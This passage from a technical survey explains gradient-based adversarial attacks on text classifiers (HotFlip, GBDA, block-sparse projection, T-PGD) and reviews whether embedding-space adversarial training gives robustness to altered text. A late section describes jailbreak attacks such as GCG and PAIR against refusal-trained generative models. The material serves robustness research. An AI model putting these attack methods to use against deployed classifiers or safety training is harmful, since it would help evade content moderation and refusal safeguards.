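where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the direction from $a$ to $b$. Half the distance, the threshold given earlier, is therefore enough only if the perturbation points straight at $b$. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which has no particular reason to point at a token. In 768 dimensions, the best aligned of 30,522 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.15. If the other tokens lay in random directions at equal distances, $\delta$ would have to be more than three times as long as the distance between tokens before conversion changed anything.

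A longer perturbation changes the token, but the new token may have little of the perturbation's effect. Suppose the margin is linear and $\delta$ points in the direction that lowers it fastest, at an angle $\theta$ to $b - a$. At the length where conversion first picks $b$ instead of $a$, the swap lowers the margin by $2\cos^2\theta$ times as much as the perturbation did. With a cosine of 0.15, that is 4.5%. The perturbed vector is then equally far from $a$ and $b$, so moving it to $b$ introduces an error as long as the perturbation.

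Real embeddings don't lie in random directions, but the same problem occurs in experiments. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, found that converting an optimized embedding to a real token often moves it too far for it to still work, although they tested models that generate text rather than classifiers.

Xu and colleagues tried nearest-token conversion on sentiment classifiers built from older kinds of network. One attack perturbed the word embeddings of short Yelp reviews in proportion to the gradient and replaced each result with the nearest word. For the texts that fooled the classifier, they measured overlap with the originals using BLEU, a score that reaches 100 for identical texts. With a small perturbation, overlap was 89, but the accuracy of a convolutional network fell only from 94.3% to 93.4%. A perturbation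 large enough to lower accuracy to 82.6% reduced the overlap to 20.6. They describe the output of such attacks as word salad.

Text attacks therefore work better if they account for the vocabulary during the search, which they can do in several ways.

### HotFlip: scoring every swap at once

HotFlip, a white-box attack from 2017, never creates a vector that lies between tokens. It uses the gradient to estimate what each possible swap would do. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, then replacing token $x_i$ with token $b$ changes the loss by approximately

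$$s(i, b) = (e(b) - e(x_i)) \cdot g_i,$$

where $e$ looks up a token's embedding. This is the linear approximation behind FGSM, applied to a step that ends on a real token. The attack maximizes $s$ over positions and tokens, subject to a limit on the number of swaps.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the margin is $3x + 4y$ and the input is at (0.10, 0.05), so the margin starts at 0.50. Suppose the vocabulary has two other tokens, at (0.02, 0.01) and (−0.05, 0). Swapping in the first would lower the margin by 0.40, and swapping in the second would lower it by 0.65. Only the second swap changes the label, even though that token is further from the input.

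One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and scoring each token swap then takes only a dot product. With BERT's vocabulary, a 20-token text has about 610,000 possible single-token swaps, and testing them all directly would take one forward pass for each.

The score is a linear approximation, which is reliable only for short steps, and a swap is a long step. This may be why a single candidate chosen by the gradient did little better than a random token in the GPT-2 comparison. Attackers usually run the model on each of the highest-scoring candidates.

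Xu and colleagues tested HotFlip limited to changing one word. On Rotten Tomatoes snippets, which average 22 words, the accuracy of a recurrent network with an attention layer fell from 78.8% to 30.1%. On Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens, the same kind of network fell only from 96.8% to 92.5%. They suggest that the results differ because the Rotten Tomatoes network had about 8,000 training examples, compared with 407,000 for Yelp, and because film reviews express sentiment more ambiguously than restaurant reviews do.

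These results are not from transformers. Xu and colleagues tested HotFlip's altered texts on a fine-tuned BERT, but BERT misclassified them less often than the networks they were made to attack did.

### GBDA: optimizing a distribution over tokens

Guo and colleagues attack transformers by making the choice of token continuous. Their method, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), gives every token in the vocabulary a score at every position. A softmax turns the scores at each position into probabilities, and the attack adjusts the scores until texts drawn from these probabilities fool the classifier.

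Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so no gradient can pass through it. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation gets round this. Adding random noise $g_{ij}$ from a Gumbel distribution to each score $\Theta_{ij}$ and taking the highest total is an exact way to draw a token. The relaxation replaces "take the highest" with a softmax:

$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T)}{\sum_v \exp((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T)}.$$

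The lower the temperature $T$, the closer the result is to a single token. If two tokens have totals of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at $T = 1$, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at $T = 0.1$. The classifier then receives the weighted average of all token embeddings, and gradients can flow back to $\Theta$.

The full objective has three terms:

$$\min_\Theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(e(\tilde\pi), y)\right] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1 - R(x, \tilde\pi)).$$

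The first is the margin loss described earlier. The second is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model, which penalizes improbable word sequences. The third uses BERTScore, which measures similarity by matching each original token with the token in the new text whose context-dependent vector is closest. None of these is a hard constraint, so GBDA has no fixed limit on the number of words it can change.

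To start the attack near the original text, Guo and colleagues set the score of each original token to 12 or 15 and all other scores to zero, which gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99% with BERT's vocabulary. After 100 optimization steps, the attack samples up to 100 texts and stops at the first one the model misclassifies. This sampling deals with the conversion problem directly, because the attack tests sequences of real tokens on the model.

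Even a sequence of real tokens may not be typeable. An attack might output the tokens "jui-" and "cy", but if a person typed "juicy", the tokenizer would split it into "juic-" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens. They calculated their accuracies after retokenizing the text.

GBDA cut the accuracy of BERT, GPT-2 and the multilingual transformer XLM to below 14% on every test set. BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 97.3% to 4.7%. On AG News, the attack changed GPT-2's label for a story about Turkey's accession talks with the European Union from world news to business. The attack replaced "European Commission" with "eurozone Union" and one mention of "Turkey" with "Barcelona". Without the fluency term, the altered story contained fragments such as "accessrage".

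Guo and colleagues don't report the share of words changed. The closest figure comes from a later comparison by the developers of T-PGD, a rival attack described below, in which GBDA changed 45% of the words in short film reviews.

### Block-sparse projection: moving only a few tokens

A more direct use of embedding-space steps is to convert back to tokens during the search instead of at the end. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, combine this with a penalty that keeps most tokens where they are. If $r_i$ is the perturbation of token $i$, they solve

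$$\min_{r} \; -L(f(X + r), y) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|r_i\|_2,$$

subject to every row of $X + r$ being the embedding of a real token.

Penalising the sum of lengths favours changes concentrated in a few tokens. Moving one token by a distance of 1 adds a penalty of $\alpha$, while moving four tokens by 0.5 each gives the same total L2 norm but adds $2\alpha$. A token is worth moving only if its gradient norm $\|g_i\|_2$ exceeds $\alpha$, because a short move of length $t$ adds $\alpha t$ to the penalty and raises the loss by at most $t\|g_i\|_2$.

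Each iteration takes a gradient step on the continuous embeddings, then finds the token at each position whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result. If the steps are too small, this search returns the previous sentence, the gradient stays the same, and the attack can loop forever. Sadrizadeh and colleagues prevent this by keeping a list of the sentences already produced. The attack continues from the embeddings of the chosen tokens only if they form a new sentence. Otherwise it continues from the continuous embeddings, so small steps add up until they change a token.

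The search begins with a large $\alpha$ and lowers it only if the attack fails. On fine-tuned GPT-2 models, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 0.4% on AG News and from 97.8% to 1.8% on Yelp reviews. On MNLI, where the model classifies a premise as supporting a hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 3.0% or 1.3%, depending on which of the two the attack changed.

The corresponding GBDA figures for GPT-2 are 6.6% on AG News and 2.9% on Yelp. The block-sparse attack's texts are less similar to the originals on average, at 0.87 on both datasets compared with 0.90 and 0.94 for GBDA. An attack that is allowed to differ more from the original should succeed more often, so the comparison doesn't quite establish that the block-sparse attack is stronger. Sadrizadeh and colleagues show that a larger $\alpha$ reduces the share of tokens changed, but they don't report that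 share with their main results.

Some of the edits are very small. One Yelp review ends by giving a restaurant "5 stars for history, 0 for food quality and flavor". Changing the 0 to a 1 moved GPT-2 from 99.90% confidence in a negative label to 96.54% confidence in a positive one.

### T-PGD: letting a language model choose the words

Nearest-token conversion treats every position separately, so the new word may not fit its neighbours. In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead convert the whole perturbed text with a masked language model. BERT learned during pretraining to predict hidden words from their context, and the layer that makes those predictions can turn any of BERT's internal vectors into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

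Their attack, T-PGD, repeats the following steps:

1. Hide one random word of the text and add a small random perturbation to the embeddings.
2. Pass the perturbed embeddings through the first several layers of a fine-tuned BERT, and use the prediction layer to turn the result into text.
3. If the text is new and closer in meaning to the original than any earlier candidate, try it on the target model. Stop if it changes the label, passes a similarity threshold and contains no antonym of an original word.
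4. Otherwise, take a gradient step that raises the loss, project the perturbation and return to step 2.

After a single small step, the perturbed vectors usually decode to the same words, as with nearest-token conversion. T-PGD takes its next step from the perturbed vectors rather than the decoded text, so the steps accumulate. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is more reliable than HotFlip's single large step, because each step is short enough for the gradient to predict the change in loss well.

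The loss has a second term, with a negative weight, that measures the prediction layer's error in reconstructing the original text, so the attack searches for perturbations that fool the classifier while keeping the text recoverable. Removing this term raised the success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 97% to 100% but lowered the average similarity score from 0.92 to 0.79.

Formally, the L2 norm of the whole perturbation must stay within a budget ε. However, the published pseudocode adds each projected perturbation to embeddings that already contain the earlier ones, so the total can exceed ε. In practice, the similarity threshold and the antonym filter limit the final text.

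T-PGD takes its gradients from the attacker's own BERT and needs only the target model's predicted labels. Against BERT, it succeeded on 97.0% of correctly classified SST-2 sentences and 94.5% of AG News stories. Given BERT's original accuracies of 89.9% and 91.2%, accuracy under attack would be about 2.7% and 5.0%.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the attack with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the gradient-based perturbations, and it still succeeded on 47.5% of the SST-2 sentences. In embedding space, random vectors of the attack's size barely changed BERT's accuracy. Noise probably succeeds more often here because conversion turns it into different words and the attack tries many candidates for each sentence. Using the gradient still doubles the success rate and gives texts closer to the originals, but much of the damage now comes simply from replacing words.

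The table compares the attacks. The two rows for XLNet, another pretrained transformer, come from Yuan and colleagues, with accuracy under attack calculated from their success rates. The HotFlip shares are one word divided by the average text length in words.

| Attack | Target | Data | Accuracy before | Under attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, one word | Recurrent network | Rotten Tomatoes | 78.8% | 30.1% | about 5% |
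| HotFlip, one word | Recurrent network | Yelp, short reviews | 96.8% | 92.5% | about 3% |
| GBDA | GPT-2 | AG News | 94.8% | 6.6% | not reported |
| Block-sparse | GPT-2 | AG News | 94.8% | 0.4% | not reported |
| GBDA, labels only | XLNet | SST-2 | 94.4% | 41% | 45% |
| T-PGD | XLNet | SST-2 | 94.4% | 2.6% | 15% |

T-PGD changed about two or three words per sentence and GBDA about seven, in sentences averaging 16.5 words. GBDA's poor result comes from a comparison run by the developers of a competing method, in which GBDA had access only to XLNet's labels. The result is therefore weak evidence of what GBDA can do with a model's own gradients.

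### PGD-BERT-Attack

*Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* modifies BERT-Attack, a black-box method that replaces words with suggestions from a masked language model. It adds the sign step and clipping of L∞ PGD.

The paper describes applying this update to the input tokens after converting the text to token IDs. That is literally impossible, because the IDs are arbitrary integers and the model has no gradient with respect to them. If the update is meant to apply to the embeddings, it is ordinary embedding-space PGD, and the perturbed embeddings must still be converted back to words.

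The paper doesn't give a method for turning perturbed embeddings back into words. After the perturbation, it projects the result onto a "perceptual space" defined by a model such as ResNet, an image-classification network, so that the altered text stays "visually indistinguishable" from the original. The method also adjusts each token's budget by its importance, but the paper gives no formula for this. The results mention a number of candidate words per position, as in BERT-Attack, so the program may still choose words as BERT-Attack does. The description doesn't show how much the gradient step contributes.

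The comparisons are also weak. PGD-BERT-Attack lowers BERT's accuracy to 4.2% on Yelp, 8.2% on IMDB and 7.4% on AG News, while changing 3.8%, 2.9% and 9.3% of the words. The accuracies reported for BERT-Attack are 5.1%, 11.4% and 10.6%, but these, along with the query counts and similarity scores, match those Guo and colleagues published in 2021. The researchers probably copied them instead of running BERT-Attack on their own models and test examples.

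The paper is not good evidence that PGD improves attacks on text. With 1,000 examples per dataset, the 0.9-point difference on Yelp is within sampling error. The 3.2-point differences on the other two datasets are larger than chance alone would usually produce, but they could come from differences in the models or texts used. Comparing query counts isn't fair either, because one attack uses the model's gradients and the other uses only its output scores. The paper leaves human evaluation to future work.

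### What counts as a small change to a text

Researchers cannot rely on ε to keep the text close to the original in any of these attacks, so they use other budgets. Xu and colleagues list four requirements for an adversarial text: it fools the classifier, resembles the original, reads naturally and keeps its true label. They measured the first three automatically but argue that only people can judge the fourth.

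The share of words changed is easy to compute, but it weights all words equally, so replacing "film" with "movie" counts as much as replacing "good" with "bad".

Similarity scores are meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning. Many researchers use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns each text into a vector, and take the cosine between the two vectors. However, a score of 0.9 does not correspond to any particular change in wording, and the threshold an attack must pass differs between papers.

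An attack can produce a fluent sentence that means something different from the original. Yuan and colleagues measured how much each attack raised a text's perplexity under GPT-2, which is higher for less probable text. Against XLNet on SST-2, GBDA raised it by 28 and T-PGD by 335, but GBDA's average similarity to the original was 0.64, compared with 0.91 for T-PGD. Automatic measures can also be badly wrong. Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to recognize acceptable sentences and found that it rated word salad as very acceptable.

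One of GBDA's examples shows why the true label needs checking after an attack. In an MNLI pair, the premise requires pesticide levels to stay within official limits where these exist. The hypothesis is "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water", and the correct label is contradiction. The attack changed "no" to "varying". The model then predicted that the premise supports the hypothesis, and the experiment counted this as a success. But the new hypothesis states that assigned values exist, which is roughly what the premise implies, so the new prediction is arguably right.

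In a similar case, the block-sparse attack changes "Most rock concerts take place" at a certain amphitheatre to "Many rock concerts take place" there. According to the premise, the amphitheatre stages rock concerts, which gives some reason to believe "many" but none to believe "most".

Yuan and colleagues shuffled together 100 original SST-2 sentences, 100 altered by T-PGD and 100 altered by BERT-Attack, then asked three judges to label the sentiment of each. The judges also rated grammar and fluency from 1 to 5.

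| Source of the sentence | Judges agree with the original label | Grammar and fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92% | 4.63 |
| T-PGD | 68% | 3.52 |
| BERT-Attack | 48% | 3.41 |

Yuan and colleagues present the judges' 68% agreement with the original labels as a sign of T-PGD's quality because BERT-Attack scored 48%, about what guessing would give on a two-class task. But the judges still disagreed with the original label on about a third of T-PGD's sentences. If the same share applied to its 97% success rate against BERT, only about 66% of attacks would change BERT's prediction while preserving the text's original label. This correction is rough, since the judges also disagreed with the labels of 8% of the unaltered sentences.

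Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with crowdworkers. Texts altered by any of the three attacks they showed to people, including HotFlip, preserved sentiment less well than unaltered texts did. They conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by changing the real sentiment, and that such texts may be of little use for training a more robust model.

For text, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the model's true robustness only if every attack counted as a success caused an error. If the new label is correct for some of the altered texts, the reported accuracy can be lower than the model's true accuracy against valid attacks. A reported accuracy of 2% could be too high, because a better search would find more errors, or too low, because many of the counted errors are correct predictions.

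### Whether the change has to go unnoticed

Anyone comparing a text with the original can see a replaced word, so attacks on text can't meet the invisibility standard used for images. Researchers disagree about which standard should replace it, and *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) describes their positions.

One view, attributed to Chen and colleagues (2022), is that an attack needn't be imperceptible. Someone trying to get an insult past an offensive-language filter doesn't care if the message looks odd, as long as readers still understand it.

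Morris and colleagues (2020) proposed non-suspicion, a weaker condition than imperceptibility. It requires that a reader who sees only the altered text not suspect that a computer has changed it. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) ask for both validity, which requires the text to keep its relevant meaning, and naturalness. A phishing e-mail has to pass the spam filter and then persuade a person, and awkward wording would make that person suspicious.

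These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different attackers. The insult and the phishing e-mail both have to keep their meaning to be of any use to the attacker, but only the e-mail also has to look natural. If the goal is just to find out whether a classifier makes mistakes, with no particular attacker in mind, a clumsy sentence is still a fair test as long as its correct label hasn't changed.

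Where naturalness matters, it is a question of degree. Morris and colleagues had ten people judge whether each of a set of film-review sentences was written by a human or altered by a computer. Half were originals and half came from TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. The judges correctly identified 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tonni and colleagues report votes that vary widely between sentences. Nine of ten judges thought a person had written "the film is hampered by its predictable plot and paper thin supporting characters", but only three thought so after TextFooler turned it into "restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities". When the attack changed "something really rather special" to "something really rather singular", nine of ten judges still thought a person had written the sentence. One unaltered review, about "a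 formula family tearjerker", got only five votes for human, the same as its altered version.

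## Whether robustness in embedding space carries over to text

To find altered text that a classifier gets wrong, an attacker has to try many replacement words, while PGD on embeddings needs only a few dozen gradient computations. Developers would save a lot of work if they could show that a classifier resists small perturbations of its embeddings and conclude from this that it also resists altered text.

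### What a ball around the embeddings covers

Robustness in embedding space carries over to text when the perturbation ball contains every permitted substitute. If each token has its own ball, a radius equal to the distance to the furthest substitute is enough, however many tokens the attacker replaces. A single L2 ball for the whole text must be larger because it has to contain several replacements at once.

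No perturbation ball in embedding space covers an edit that changes the number of tokens. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) gives the example of dropping the "a" from "card", which turns one token into two, "c" and "rd". The new text has an extra row of embeddings and every later token moves to a new position, so no perturbation of the original embeddings can produce it.

Small balls around a token's embedding contain no replacement tokens, and balls large enough to contain them also include many points that don't correspond to any permitted text. If a token has ten permitted substitutes, the differences between their embeddings and its own span a subspace of at most 10 dimensions, out of 768. The ball extends just as far in all the other dimensions, so a classifier can fail at points there and still classify every permitted replacement correctly.

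Robustness within a small ball in embedding space might still help against altered text. Suppose training halves the gradient of the margin. If the margin were linear, every word replacement would then lower it by half as much, even when the new word's embedding lies far outside the ball. A replacement that previously lowered the margin from 3.2 to −0.8 would lower it only to 1.2. But training constrains the model only inside the ball, and the margin may fall steeply beyond it, so this extrapolation needs testing.

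### Adversarial training as a test

Adversarial training is a good way to test this, because it raises robustness in embedding space directly. It looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta), y)\right].$$

At each training step, the inner maximization attacks a batch of texts in embedding space with the weights fixed. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights, as in ordinary training, to lower the loss on the perturbed embeddings. The attack has to be repeated at each step because a perturbation that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights. FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses the weight gradients from every step of the attack. They report that the largest rise in loss near a text's embeddings is smaller after FreeLB training than after PGD training.

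If this robustness carries over to text, the trained models should resist text attacks better than ordinary models do. If they don't, the robustness may not have carried over, or the training may not have made the models much more robust in embedding space. Most experiments on classifiers test the trained model only with text attacks, so they can't rule out the second explanation.

### Two studies of BERT that disagree

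Altinisik and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) compared the two kinds of training on film reviews. They trained some BERT models on altered texts and others on PGD perturbations of the embeddings, then ran four word-replacement attacks on each. The table shows attack success rates for ordinary BERT, one of the three models trained on altered texts, and the PGD-trained model.

| Attack | Data | Ordinary BERT | Trained on BERT-Attack texts | Trained with PGD |
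|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Rotten Tomatoes | 82.1% | 79.3% | 87.8% |
| | IMDB | 80.6% | 72.8% | 94.7% |
| A2T | Rotten Tomatoes | 33.8% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| | IMDB | 59.5% | 49.4% | 43.0% |
| BAE | Rotten Tomatoes | 52.1% | 44.0% | 52.9% |
| | IMDB | 68.8% | 57.9% | 61.0% |
| PSO | Rotten Tomatoes | 79.8% | 74.7% | 80.7% |
| | IMDB | 46.4% | 30.2% | 66.2% |

Training on adversarial texts from BERT-Attack made the model more robust in every comparison. PGD training made it more vulnerable to TextFooler and PSO on both datasets, and on IMDB it raised the average attack success rate from 63.8% to 66.2%.

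PGD training did clearly help against A2T. A2T uses the size of the loss gradient to choose which word to replace, while the other three attacks choose without gradients. PGD training tends to shrink gradients near the original text, so A2T may have picked less effective words to replace. If so, part of the improvement is gradient masking rather than robustness.

PGD training also raised accuracy on unaltered Rotten Tomatoes snippets from 85.3% to 86.6%, while all three kinds of training on altered texts lowered it. On IMDB, PGD training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while training on altered texts took roughly 20 times as long. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that embedding-space training is best for accuracy on ordinary text and input-space training is best for robustness. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good understanding of how perturbations of embeddings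 correspond to changes in text.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, got very different results. They proposed a defence that compresses BERT's output before classification, and trained BERT with PGD and FreeLB for comparison. They attacked 1,000 texts each from SST-2 and AG News and 200 from IMDB, and let each attack change at most 15% of the words. This table gives accuracy under attack. DeepWordBug edits characters.

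| Data | Attack | Ordinary BERT | Trained with PGD | Trained with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 25.3% | 27.9% | 29.5% |
| | DeepWordBug | 39.2% | 40.3% | 42.5% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 9.1% | 59.0% | 13.6% |
| | DeepWordBug | 25.3% | 65.7% | 22.3% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.8% | 35.7% | 38.3% |
| | DeepWordBug | 24.3% | 41.7% | 57.5% |

On SST-2, PGD training helped by only 2.6 points, which is not much more than the sampling error with 1,000 sentences. The gains on AG News and IMDB were far too large to be chance.

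Many of DeepWordBug's edits break a word into several tokens, a change that no ball around the original embeddings covers. Yet PGD training raised accuracy against DeepWordBug on AG News by 40 points. If this result is reliable, robustness can extend well beyond the perturbations used in training. But FreeLB also trains on perturbed embeddings and had almost no effect on AG News, so such training doesn't guarantee wider robustness.

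The two papers contradict each other on IMDB. PGD training raised TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 94.7% in the first and lowered it from 99.1% to 61.4% in the second.

### A collapse on toxic comments

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to recognize toxic text on Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains machine-generated statements about minority groups. They attacked the classifiers with PGD-BERT-Attack and kept the altered texts that caused errors, so the original classifiers score about 0% on these texts by construction. They then trained new classifiers for ten epochs with FGM (ε = 1.0), which perturbs the embeddings by one step along the gradient.

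On Jigsaw, both models gained protection and then lost it as training continued. BERT's accuracy on the altered texts fell from 42.7% after the third epoch to 10.9% after the fourth, and RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% after the first to 12.4% after the second. Accuracy on unaltered comments stayed between about 93% and 95%, so testing only on those would not have revealed the drop. On ToxiGen, BERT's accuracy on altered texts stayed between 31% and 35%, and RoBERTa's rose from 22.9% to a best of 38.7%.

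Furniturewala and Zubiaga blame each Jigsaw classifier's dependence on a single attention head. Switching off that head in the original classifiers raised accuracy on the altered texts by 50.5 points for BERT and 70.4 for RoBERTa. They argue that FGM's gradients come mainly through this head and push the model to rely on it too heavily. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the head and repeating the training. FGM's single large step could also be responsible, since it trains the model against only one point on the edge of the perturbation ball.

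The Jigsaw scores are also a poor measure of robustness. Only 583 of the 7,400 attacked comments were toxic, and 5,026 attacks on BERT succeeded, so at least 88% of the successful attacks must have made BERT call a harmless comment toxic. A classifier that labelled everything harmless would get all of these right. The swings between epochs may partly reflect changes in how readily the model calls an odd-looking text toxic.

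ToxiGen is better balanced, but its test appears to reuse the texts that fooled the original classifiers instead of attacking the retrained ones. Retraining without perturbations would probably correct some of the same errors, and a new attack would find others, so the gains of 35 to 39 points probably overstate the protection. Training on altered texts from the same attack reached 45.3% for BERT and 58.9% for RoBERTa, again better than training on embeddings.

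### Gains when training data are scarce

Cohen and colleagues studied parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes most of a pretrained model's weights and trains a small number of others. LoRA, a common version, trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix and adds their product to it. The researchers perturbed the embeddings by one L∞ step of 0.0001 and tested the models on random typing and wording errors, which are milder than attacks.

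The table shows how many percentage points the perturbations added to the accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT. The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3 on a small part of Banking77, a set of questions from bank customers.

| Weights trained | Unaltered text | Word replaced | Word deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit (bias terms only) | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
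| Adapter (small added modules) | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| All weights | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Accuracy rose most on unaltered text in every row, so the gap between unaltered and noisy text widened, although Cohen and colleagues present these gains as robustness. The perturbations seem mainly to have helped the models learn the task from few examples. This also fits their results for BERT with LoRA on unaltered text, where accuracy rose from 36.3% to 43.3% with 5% of the training data but only from 91.6% to 91.8% with all of it.

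Learning and robustness are easier to tell apart on a second dataset, BLESS, where the task is to classify the relation between two words, because accuracy on unaltered text had little room to improve. Perturbing the embeddings during training left accuracy on unaltered text at 89.8% and changed accuracy after a deleted character from 60.67% to 60.84%. When training also included misspelled texts, chosen with the same kind of gradient score as HotFlip, that accuracy reached 65.14%.

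Cohen and colleagues' explanation is that edits which break tokens fall outside the ball, while most word-level edits fall inside it. The claim about word-level edits is doubtful because it rests on a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, in which a point far outside the ball can appear to be inside. At ε = 0.0001, the ball contains a replacement word only if its embedding differs from the original by at most 0.0001 in every entry. Even the closest pair of tokens in BERT-tiny is 300 times further apart than that.

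Making the ball larger didn't solve the problem. With about 1,000 training examples, BERT with LoRA scored 66.4% on Banking77 without perturbations and 72.9% at ε = 0.0001, but its score fell to 63.0% at 0.001 and 4.4% at 0.01. If BERT's tokens are spaced roughly like BERT-tiny's, this kind of training failed well before the ball was large enough to contain a neighbouring word.

### Evidence from generative models

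Stronger evidence that robustness can carry over comes from models that generate text. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five such models to refuse harmful requests while an attack perturbed the embeddings of the request. They then tested the models with attacks that produce real text, including GCG, which appends an optimized string of tokens to the request, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Average robustness rose for every model, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. Fine-tuning one model in the same way without perturbations gave no improvement, so the perturbations were necessary.

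They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value they report, 0.0075, corresponds to a sample of only four models, all variants of Gemma.

*MIXAT* (2025) tested the same training method against a wider range of attacks. For Zephyr-7B, the method cut GCG's success rate from 85% to 5%, but PAIR's only from 97.5% to 42.5%. At least one attack still succeeded on 70% of the harmful requests. Training only on persuasive rewordings of the requests left GCG with a success rate of 55%. Adding embedding perturbations to both original and reworded requests during training reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 15%. Embedding perturbations therefore seem to complement altered text in training rather than replace it.

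### Why the results differ

The perturbation budgets differ so much that these experiments hardly test the same method. The table includes the FreeLB baseline settings from *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026).

| Source | Perturbation budget in training | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Altinisik and colleagues | L2, 0.003 | 3 |
| Cohen and colleagues | L∞, 0.0001 (L2 of 0.0028 per token) | 1 |
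| *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* | L2, 0.15 to 0.6 | 3 |
| Furniturewala and Zubiaga | 1.0, by convention L2 | 1 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | L2 per token, 5% to 10% of the average embedding size | 10 |

Altinisik and colleagues' budget of 0.003 is 50 to 200 times smaller than the FreeLB budgets. It is also about 17 times smaller than the smallest budget Gao and Oates used against BERT, where even an optimized universal vector lowered accuracy on SST-2 by only 3.6 points. A model trained at 0.003 probably had little to learn from the perturbations. That could explain why its robustness didn't improve, but not why TextFooler did better against it.

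Even the stated budget can be misleading. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) points out that with a fixed step size, the number of steps determines how far training explores. In its experiments without a norm limit, more steps could improve both clean accuracy and accuracy under word-replacement attacks. However, *SemRoDe* (2024) found that after enough steps the perturbed embedding is nearest to a different token, which need not be a synonym, and that training with too many such changes made the defence worse. The useful range may therefore lie between balls too small to improve robustness and balls large enough to contain words with other meanings.

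Text length may matter too. In a short SST-2 sentence, a single word can determine the sentiment, and replacing it may change the correct label. A news story or a long review contains several pieces of evidence for its label, so an attacker has to combine many smaller effects, and a smoother model can weaken each of them. This fits the small gain on SST-2 and the lack of one on BLESS, where damaging one word damages half the input. Text length doesn't explain why FreeLB failed on AG News or why the two studies of BERT disagree on IMDB.

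A limit on word changes could explain part of that disagreement. Suppose PGD training raises the share of words TextFooler must replace from 8% to 20%. The attack would then fail in an experiment with a 15% limit but still succeed in one without a limit. How researchers run an attack can also change the result. Against the Zephyr model trained on embedding perturbations, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests in Xhonneux and colleagues' test and on 42.5% in *MIXAT*. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one classifier at a range of budgets, then measure its minimum adversarial radius and its accuracy under a fixed set of text attacks.

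## How robust distilled transformers are

Developers often replace a large classifier with a smaller model that imitates it, because the smaller one runs faster and needs less memory. DistilBERT, the classifier in many of the examples so far, was trained to imitate BERT. Results for BERT don't automatically apply to DistilBERT, which has half as many layers and different weights. That training may also have made DistilBERT easier or harder to attack.

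### How distillation works

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the method in 2015. Ordinary training uses only the correct label of each example, while distillation adds soft labels, the probabilities the teacher assigns to every label.

The teacher and student both divide their logits by a temperature $\tau$ before applying softmax. Suppose the teacher gives an MNLI pair logits of 4 for "supports", 2 for "neither" and −2 for "contradicts". At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, so the soft labels add little to the correct label. At $\tau = 10$ they are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. The ranking is the same, but the student now gets a clear signal that "neither" was closer to correct than "contradicts".

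*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual loss, which combines both kinds of label:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{hard}}(f_S(x), y) + (1-\alpha) \sum_c p_T^{\tau}(c)\,\ln\frac{p_T^{\tau}(c)}{p_S^{\tau}(c)}.$$

Here $L_{\text{hard}}$ is the cross-entropy with the true label, and $p_T^{\tau}$ and $p_S^{\tau}$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $\tau$. The sum over the labels $c$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

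Three well-known students of BERT use distillation mainly during pretraining, before anyone has chosen a classification task:

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Numbers per embedding | What the student imitates |
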